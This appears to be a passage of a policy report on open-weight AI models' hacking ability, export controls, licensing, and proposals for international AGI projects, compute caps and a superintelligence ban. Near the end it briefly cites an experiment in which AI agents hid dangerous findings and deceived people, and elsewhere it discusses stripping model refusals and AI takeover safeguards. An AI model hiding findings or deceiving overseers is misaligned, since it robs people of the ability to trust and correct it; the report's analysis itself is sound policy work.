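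A developer can also try to remove the dangerous ability. The Beijing company Moonshot says it measured how well its Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and reduced this ability before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). AISI later tested the model on simulated company networks. It refused none of the tasks and did about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Moonshot may have weakened the model's exploit writing, since breaking into a network takes many other skills, but the published model was still very good at hacking.

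A model's size is a weak barrier to misuse. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is built, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and running such a model at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. But attackers can rent hardware by the hour. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that AISI's successful attacks with K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each. A hosting company could watch for misuse and refuse suspicious customers, but an attacker would look for a company that didn't.

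### How far open models lag behind

Three groups have measured how long open models take to match closed ones, each in a different way.

AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, the easiest suitable for someone like a data analyst and the hardest for a specialist with ten years' experience. It also had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also did little to get the best performance from the open models, so the real lag may be slightly shorter than measured.

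The research group Epoch AI combines hacking benchmarks into a single score. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Jaeho Lee and Barry looked for the date when the best closed models scored about the same as today's best open model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index of ability instead. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score and counted the days between them.

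| Measurement in 2026 | Open model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July, network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
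| Raschka, December, general index | Amazon Ergo (United States) | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

The figures differ partly because the groups measure the lag to different end dates. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch AI counts back from October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. If the lag is counted back from then, Epoch AI's scores put it at roughly four to six months, close to AISI's result. Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro rose from 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, to 93 on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

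How far a downloadable model lags also depends on the ability measured. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer. But in a joint American and British test of hacking ability the same month, it scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. GLM-5.2, by contrast, lagged less in hacking than overall. NIST rated it equal to a model four months older in hacking and to one six months older in overall ability.

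Open models have not been steadily catching up in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In hacking, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven in July 2026, and by December it thought this gap had "broadly held".

### What the lag means for a capability withheld today

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so AISI's range of four to seven months would put a downloadable equivalent between early August and early November. In October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, just below Mythos Preview's 165. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then reported that Moonshot's model matched Mythos Preview's successor on three new simulated networks, though neither model could complete the hardest one. Anthropic had released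 Mythos 5 to partners on 9 June, 148 days before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open models left little point in debating whether to restrict Mythos. That goes too far, because defenders could repair software in the months before a comparable open model was released. But two days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws. An attacker would still have to find the unpatched flaws independently, but K3.1 Pro is good at finding flaws.

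The same reasoning gives a rough timetable for any secret capability. Let L be the lag in months, a the number of months for which the laboratory has already had the capability, and D the further time defenders need. Defenders finish before a downloadable equivalent arrives if

D < L − a.

Suppose the models that found the encryption weaknesses were two months old on 5 December. If open models lag four to seven months behind them, an open model might be able to find the weaknesses between February and May 2027. Even Anthropic and OpenAI may still be replacing their own encryption then.

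These dates are a basis for planning, not a forecast. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities, and finding a new attack on encryption is closer to mathematical research than to hacking. Open developers may also catch up more slowly with a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use. When a closed model is available, competitors can train their own models on its answers, a technique called *distillation*. Nobody has measured how much distillation shortens the usual lag.

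### Export controls and the remaining chokepoints

Export controls can't retrieve a file that is already on the internet. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

An obvious way to restrict downloadable models is to regulate developers before they publish the weights. The United States could require an American company to get a licence before putting weights where foreigners can download them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Even without the exemption, the rule would not have stopped Z.ai or Moonshot from releasing their models, because they publish from China.

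Governments can also restrict who uses a closed model, as the order of 12 June did. If distillation is important, keeping competitors away from the best American models could lengthen the lag. But an order aimed only at competitors would require reliable identity checks, which Anthropic lacked in June. Even with those checks, a competitor could pay someone else to query the model.

Chips are much harder to copy than weights. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Raschka's figures offer some support, since a Chinese company with far less hardware to draw on was only three months behind. But the figures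 do not prove that the controls had no effect, because Chinese companies might not have been behind at all without the controls.

Chip controls may also encourage open publication. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Chinese start-ups struggle to find enough chips both to serve customers and to train their next models. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the model on their own hardware. A policy meant to slow Chinese AI may therefore have given its developers another reason to give it away. (Limits on computing power as such belong to the proposals for international agreements.)

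### Licences and free speech

A licensing law could require permission before anyone publishes the weights of a powerful model. In the United States, this would raise a constitutional question, because courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission to speak. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

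In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence for encryption source code. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999, reasoning that programmers use code to express ideas to one another, though it later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case. That argument is harder to make for a model's weights, because nobody can read a trillion numbers and follow the idea. But researchers do publish weights to share their results. A government able to refuse licences could also use that power against companies it disliked.

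In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a fair licensing system required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, and to prove their case there. A similar rule for model weights would give officials perhaps a few weeks to prove that a model was dangerous, which the June order did not require them to do.

In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) favours mandatory safety testing for every model, whatever its country of origin. Testers would have to examine an open model with its refusals removed, since attackers would remove them. The rule could stop American companies from offering a Chinese model that had failed or never taken the test, but the Chinese developer could still publish it.

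### Bans and the House chairmen's report

An outright ban would have the same limit. *Where the Weight Lies* (Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban would look like and whether a government could enforce it. The government could order American websites to remove the files and forbid cloud companies from running them. Most businesses would comply. Someone planning to break into a bank would download the file from a foreign site, and the ban is unlikely to deter them.

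In the misuse formula, a ban would reduce N, the number of people with access, but mostly by excluding people whose p is close to zero. The average p of the remaining users would rise, so the risk would fall much less than the number of users. If China joined, a ban on future models would be more effective than one on existing models, because only a handful of companies can train such models and nobody would have copies yet.

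On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees made a narrower proposal: to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead. In their report, which The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they object that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash are adopting the Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to customise, and warn that removing them later would take years.

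This could protect government systems from hidden flaws in a Chinese model and reduce dependence on suppliers in a rival country. It would do almost nothing about misuse, because everyone else could still use Kimi. Spying is also less of a concern than with a Chinese app, since a company can run the weights on its own computers without sending data to the developer. The chairs want more American open models, which shows that they are mainly worried about Chinese influence rather than openness.

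Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open models cannot be recalled and have no "kill switch", but thinks an American ban would be a big mistake because other countries would use Chinese models instead. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The money could pay for research into safeguards that users cannot easily remove, but until such safeguards exist, the programme would also fund more models that cannot be recalled.

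### Whether China will keep publishing

President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a promise that China would keep releasing model weights. Webster points out that in the same speech Xi called for security and "controllability", and for better measures against loss of control. The Chinese government has long demanded both development and security, and Webster thinks it has not decided how to balance them for open models.

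The Chinese government could stop the releases, so it presumably does not yet find them too dangerous. The releases bring Chinese technology into offices around the world, attract investors and put pressure on expensive American competitors. Companies can also make money from products and services built around a free model. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives the weights away, sells the technology that goes with them and ends up controlling what its users depend on, and compares this to Huawei's strategy in telecoms.

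Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state already monitors its internet closely. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is more likely to do so. When he wrote in August, the American and British governments still rated the best Chinese models well behind at hacking. K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5, which weakens his reason for expecting Beijing to tolerate the releases.

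Chinese companies have also become more cautious. KrASIA reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for security checks and at first limited its most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. If Beijing stopped the releases, the models already published would stay in circulation, but the lag would probably grow, since the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

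### The case for openness

Besides arguing that restrictions won't work, supporters of openness can point to benefits for research. Some safety research is impossible without the weights, because the researcher has to look inside the model or change it. AISI's own staff do such work. A downloaded model also stays the same, so another team can repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a closed model at any time.

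Open models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models, safeguards on leading American models prevented staff from using them for the investigation, so they used GLM-5.2, an open model. The case complicates the view that closed models are the safe option, since the attack involved a closed developer's models.

Open models are often cheaper than closed ones, which helps attackers as well as schools and hospitals. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Open models are not always cheaper, though. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 but the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

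Open weights also support national autonomy. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats the possible end of open releases as a matter of "AI sovereignty", which broadly means a country's ability to run the AI it depends on without another country's permission. The events of June are the best argument for it. A hospital in Brazil that had built its services on Fable 5 would have lost the model for over two weeks because of a decision in Washington in which Brazil had no say. With weights on its own computers, the hospital could have carried on, though it would still have depended on imported chips and on a foreign developer for the next version.

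The most important argument for open models is that they limit concentrated power. If only two or three companies have the strongest models, they can set prices, refuse customers and favour their allies, and a government can control everyone by controlling those companies. An open model a few months behind theirs gives people an alternative, which limits how badly those companies can treat them. Unlike a law, it still protects people when the government is abusing its power.

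How much protection open models offer depends on the pace of AI progress. If research ran ten times as fast, an open model six months behind the leading one would be behind by five years of progress at the old pace, too far to be much of a check. The leading company could also run many more copies of its model than its rivals could, because publishing weights doesn't give rivals more data centres. Open models are therefore a real check on ordinary abuses of market power, but would be a much weaker one in a technology explosion.

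### The marginal-risk test

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by their *marginal risk*, the extra harm compared with what people could already do using closed models and other tools. A model that explains how to write a fraudulent email adds little danger if a web search does the same. Kapoor and colleagues asked anyone claiming such a risk to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what open models add, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. They found that most research at the time had not done this.

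Epoch AI published better evidence from a controlled test in October 2026. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code some time before the finished update reaches users, so an attacker can study a fix and work out the flaw while users are still vulnerable. GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases and produced working attacks for about $1,000 each. The attacks only required a victim to visit a malicious website.

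The test shows that the threat is real and what an attack costs. Fully measuring the marginal risk would also require knowing what attackers could do without an open model. Skilled people have long studied repairs in this way, and some could get help from a closed model despite its safeguards. The test also suggests that Mozilla could reduce the threat by shortening the time between publishing a repair and delivering the update.

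*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) looks at events outside the laboratory. In early autumn, Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had published Mythos in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. What people called "Black October" followed, with a rush of serious flaws in widely used software and more reports of hacking. Lambert still expects an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a sudden disaster, but he is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

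The evidence from October is hard to interpret. A rise in reported flaws can mean that defenders are finding and repairing more of them, and Lambert's evidence does not show whether the attackers used AI models, or which ones. That no disaster occurred in the first month or so was also weak evidence, because criminals need time to build a business around a new tool.

The marginal-risk test also has a weakness when developers release models often. Each new model may pass because it adds little risk over the one before, but these small increases add up. Within months, the best downloadable model went from well behind the leading American models at hacking to level with Mythos 5. Anyone using the test should therefore compare a new model with those available on a fixed earlier date, as well as with its predecessor.

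### Whether closed models are the more urgent danger

Some evidence suggests that open weights are not the most pressing problem. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's hacking index, and GLM-5.3 scored 160. The encryption weaknesses came from models that only two companies could use. If a black ball is near the limit of what AI can discover, a closed laboratory will probably draw it first, and restricting open models would not prevent that.

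This is a good reason to supervise closed laboratories now, but it doesn't make open weights safe. Bostrom's type 1 danger depends more on how many people have a capability than on who has it first. A model doesn't have to be the strongest in the world to help someone make a pathogen. If a closed model becomes strong enough to do so, the lag suggests that an open one could follow within about half a year.

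### What would decide the dispute

For hacking, the danger of open models depends mostly on whether defenders can fix flaws before those models catch up with closed ones. Maintainers have repaired one in eight reported flaws after seven months. If they repaired most within four months, society could tolerate open models that trail closed ones by about as much as they do now. Investigators could also record which models attackers used. The case for restricting future releases would be much stronger if most serious attacks relied on open models and would have failed without them. If attackers did just as well with stolen accounts on closed services, restrictions would lose the benefits of openness and add little safety.

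Biology needs a stricter standard because human bodies can't be patched like software. Developers could test whether they have removed a dangerous ability by giving outside experts the weights and a budget, then measuring how much it costs to restore the ability. The removal would be nearly worthless if an expert could reverse it for $1,000. But if that took millions of dollars and a specialist team, the removal would stop most of the people counted in the misuse formula, and the developer could publish the rest of the model with much less risk. The experts would have to run this test before publication, since a bad result afterwards would come too late.

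## Proposals for a single AI project and for international limits on AI

Experts can test a model only for the dangerous abilities they know to look for, and the next weapon may be one that nobody has imagined. Several writers therefore propose that governments control AI development itself, before there is a model to test. If AI systems are going to make most of the dangerous discoveries, a government that controls their development also controls those discoveries, without having to predict them. The chip supply offers a means of control, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few factories can make.

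The boldest proposals would put all advanced AI development into one project. Others would let several companies and countries develop it but limit how advanced their systems can be.

### How Intelsat worked

Will MacAskill's plan for a joint project, "Intelsat for AGI", is unusually detailed and includes a draft treaty. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he presents the plan as a tentative best guess and expects many of the details to be wrong.

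Intelsat, an international organisation, built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology to build one alone. It chose to work with partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and because it expected the telephone company AT&T to build a network that served only rich countries. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Five years later the network covered the globe, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

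Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was expected to use the network, and the United States had 60.1 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so at least one European country had to agree. If members did not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, and the Europeans alone could no longer block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

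The United States got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

MacAskill copies this feature in his draft treaty, which calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. But in 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States was giving up power it would probably have lost anyway. A lead in AI might instead grow if the leader's AI systems speed up its research. The country with the majority would then have much less reason to renegotiate.

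### Why MacAskill wants a monopoly

The project could slow down at dangerous moments because no competitor would be close behind. MacAskill thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The project could also ban especially dangerous uses, favour helpful ones and guard its models more easily.

He wants a coalition to hold the monopoly because he fears that a single country in control of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, could become a world dictatorship. In a coalition of democracies, each government would worry about the others and insist on checks. Concentration of power is still one of his main hesitations about the plan.

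The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later. He admits the list is unjust to most of the world's population.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This could bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill would gladly accept in exchange for more control over the later stages.

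Members would promise not to train other models with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's approval. They would also have to let the project verify that any such model wasn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, a run of 10^27 operations would take about 290,000 of these chips 100 days.

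### One vote, worked through

Members receive shares in return for their investment, and votes follow shares.

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into a model and when to release it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

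Suppose the United States wants to release a new model, and countries have bought all the shares on sale. It has 52 per cent of the votes and needs 66.7 per cent. If all eight other founders agree, the total is 67 per cent and the proposal barely passes. If Germany objects, the total falls to 65.1 per cent, assuming the eight hold equal shares of about 1.9 per cent each, and the United States must also win over some countries outside the founding group. Four founders with 7.5 per cent of the shares between them can stop the United States on a major decision however everyone else votes, because only five of the nine founders would have agreed.

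This protection depends almost entirely on the founders' rule, which MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out. Under that draft, the United States could lose the support of all eight allies and still get the 14.7 points it needs from other shareholders.

The United States might not even need other countries' votes for a two-thirds majority. Companies can buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, countries would hold the other 77 per cent. If only the countries' shares counted towards the total, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent. The same would be true on the first day, before companies had bought any shares. MacAskill does not settle whether shares without votes count towards the total, so a government thinking of joining should make that one of its first questions.

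Poorer countries would have very little say. Half of the reserved 10 per cent would be split equally among countries in good standing and half by population, so even India would receive only about 1 per cent. The governing board would have seats only for countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment.

### Split keys, kill switches and non-members

Votes matter little if one member can take the model. MacAskill would therefore encrypt the weights, if this is technically feasible, and distribute the parts so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agree.

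Cryptographers have known how to split a secret like this since 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. Someone picks a line whose height at x = 0 is 7, such as 7 + 3x, and gives each country one of its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two countries can draw the line through their points and read the key at x = 0. One country alone learns nothing useful, because lines through its point can have any height there. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, which hide the key completely. To require six countries out of nine, the line is replaced with a curve that takes six points to determine.

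Splitting the key protects a stored copy of the weights much better than a working one, because the chips running a model need its weights unlocked, and half of the project's chips would be in the United States. MacAskill would also give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres, so that they could shut everything down if the United States tried to take over.

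Countries outside the project could remain in good standing by verifiably staying below the training limit and not attacking members. They would get part of the profits, cheap but restricted use of the project's models, permission to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade related to AI. The project would decide who was in good standing by a two-thirds vote, and its founders would hold 67 per cent of the votes.

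The United States has reasons to join the plan, since it would share the costs and secure its supply of chips. The allies have bargaining power because nobody can produce the most advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions. That makes American consent more likely, but it requires the allies to choose the right ones in advance.

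### A world consortium, a national project and open companies

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed something closer to a world monopoly. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. They would share the benefits equitably and would not restrict narrow AI, such as a program that reads medical scans. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address whether governments would agree to this.

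*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) added that MAGIC would work in closed facilities on an isolated network and hold emergency shutdown drills. Nobody else could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, about the amount used to train ChatGPT. That limit is now out of date. In 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, which took about 38 times as many operations to train, so the consortium would have to start by catching up with a model that anyone can download.

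The United States and its allies could also merge their efforts into a single Western project, with or without a treaty. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, very tentatively, that merging would do more harm than good. Western companies would stop racing one another, but regulation might achieve much of that anyway, and competition pushes companies to expose one another's mistakes. The effect on China is unclear, because combining chips could give the West a longer lead and so more time to pause, or it could frighten China into a merger of its own.

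A single AI project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would attract more determined thieves because one successful break-in would give them everything.

Forethought's deciding objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor to push it to sell its best models, and few outsiders would understand the technology well enough to notice misconduct. Someone might secretly train the AI to be loyal to one leader. The government could write rules against all this and let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But without competitors to force it to sell good products, a monopoly would do so only as long as somebody enforced the rules.

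In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes keeping AGI development in companies, under stronger government oversight, and letting anyone in the world, including foreign governments, buy shares in them. This would rely on existing corporate law and stock markets and need no new world body, which is an advantage if there is little time left. Foreign shareholders, such as a Chinese or Brazilian pension fund, would also gain if an American company succeeded, so their countries would have something to lose by sabotaging it.

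Shares are a weak form of control, though. A founder can hold stock with extra votes, and the host government can regulate, tax or seize the company even if foreign shareholders object. People with no savings would get nothing unless their governments invested for them.

| Design | Power concentration | Theft of the model | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | United States decides most things; allies can block major decisions if the founders' rule holds | Split keys and strong security, but nine governments have to be trustworthy | Stops among members; China might join or race |
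| MAGIC | One body for the whole world, overseen by member states | One isolated facility | Stops if every capable country joins |
| Single Western project | One project close to one government | Better defences, more tempting target | Falls within the West; unclear with China |
| Open global investment | Several companies can check one another; the host government has the upper hand | Each company guards its own models | Continues, though foreign shareholders have less to fear from losing |

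### Caps on computing power

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, opposes building superintelligence for now, even in a joint project. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he proposes hard caps on computing power of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one. The second cap is roughly the peak output of 100,000 H100 chips. Controls built into the chips would help enforce both caps. Developers would also face strict legal liability for systems that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

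The training cap was above the largest known runs when Aguirre wrote, so it would have had little effect on companies at first. But computing power for training is growing 4.5-fold a year, so if the largest run were half the permitted size, new runs would reach the cap in under six months. A government that adopts the cap late would have to deal with models that already exceed it.

Forethought has also published a proposal that would take effect only in an emergency. Once AI crossed agreed thresholds of ability, the United States would pause its most advanced AI development for a month and call other countries together to draft treaties. A month is very short for negotiating a treaty. The Intelsat negotiations took about two years. Preparing drafts beforehand would help more than a longer pause without preparation.

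### Threatening to sabotage a monopoly

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, expect rivals to resist any attempt at a monopoly. Their strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls its plan for deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state raced to build superintelligence, others would sabotage it, first with cyberattacks on the training run and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. Because every state knows this, none should try. For nonproliferation, governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material and would protect model weights from theft, chiefly to keep both away from terrorists. Competitiveness includes making more chips at home, so that a war over Taiwan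 would not cut off the supply.

A simple calculation shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Let V be what a state gains from winning the race, C what it loses if rivals stop it, and s the probability that they do stop it. Racing doesn't pay if

s > V / (V + C).

If the prize for building superintelligence is worth nine times the loss from being sabotaged, sabotage must succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to deter a project. Nuclear deterrence is easier because retaliation would destroy far more than an attacker could hope to gain. Sabotage also has to come at the right moment. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run about to produce superintelligence looks much like one about to produce an ordinary improvement in a chatbot. A government might strike too early, or only after the model had been copied.

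The threat is also a problem for MacAskill's project. A country shut out of AI trade would have strong reason to target the coalition's data centres, which is partly why his offers to non-members are so generous.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would make superintelligence illegal in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also includes AI that someone could easily modify to match human abilities. Individual violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their right to exist.

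The bill would also pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Companies would then need to submit plans before development and get approval before release. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the ban extends to "precursor characteristics", which include deceiving people and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The new department would work with diplomats on an international ban.

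Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and they will have to start again unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. President Trump could also veto it. In the week the bill was unveiled, he told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win.

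The definition would cause problems even in a more supportive Congress. A court could reasonably find that the best models of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks. The experiment in which agents hid dangerous findings showed that some models also deceive people. Companies might then have to remove these abilities or destroy models that millions of people use. A clear limit on computing power would be easier to obey and harder for an official to apply selectively, though Sanders and Casar may want a broad law.

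A national ban would also leave Chinese companies free to continue. Casar told reporters that some people in the industry opposed a mandatory pause for this reason.

Diplomacy has barely begun. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House said the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News (2026) described the agreement as a channel for AI safety. The same week, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause but wanted institutions that could set standards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Aguirre (2026, *Statement*) welcomed the calls for restraint at the UN and said the situation required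 practical solutions.

### Developments that would put restraint out of reach

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could prevent governments from imposing limits on AI later if they wait. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a plan in which states would ban training above a set amount of computing power, gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

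He then lists fifteen developments that would undermine the plan and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less computing power; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can survive and spread without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; power spreading beyond the United States and China |
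| Possible | Tricks that fool the chip monitors; lobbying by AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

Better algorithms are the most predictable of these. Estimates of how much they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations today. At threefold a year, somebody could train an equally capable model three years from now with about 11,000 H100 chips running for 100 days, instead of 290,000. At sixtyfold, one or two chips would be enough. The high estimate may well be wrong, or the trend may not last, but even at the low estimate, officials would have to keep lowering the cap.

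Training a dangerous model may end the period when limits can be enforced, even if nobody releases the model. Training can take 100,000 chips, but a handful can run the finished model, so inspectors who once watched a few huge data centres would have to watch thousands of small ones. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival government, because copies could remain. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and normal training leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints. Barnett considers verified deletion an unsolved problem, yet the Sanders–Casar bill would have an agency supervise deletion.

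Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that greatly helps to develop another model that causes a catastrophe. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had doubled in speed, largely because of AI, which suggests that some companies may be near or past this threshold. Nobody knows for certain, and Barnett expects governments to recognise the threshold only after crossing it.

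He therefore wants them to act now on measures that would be fairly cheap. They could require chips to report their location, keep chip production concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, and make companies disclose what their models can do. To keep chips traceable, he would also limit small buyers' direct purchases and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would make inspection easier, but it would also give Amazon, Microsoft and Google more power over everyone else, a drawback he does not weigh.

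### Verification

Each of these plans requires checking that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model. Chips are easier to watch than DNA, and in one way easier than uranium, because a training run at the limit is enormous. With cooling, 290,000 H100 chips would draw around 400 megawatts, enough for a few hundred thousand homes. Satellites and electricity records would reveal such a site. If training became three times more efficient each year, however, after three years the same model would need only about 15 megawatts, and the building would look like any other data centre.

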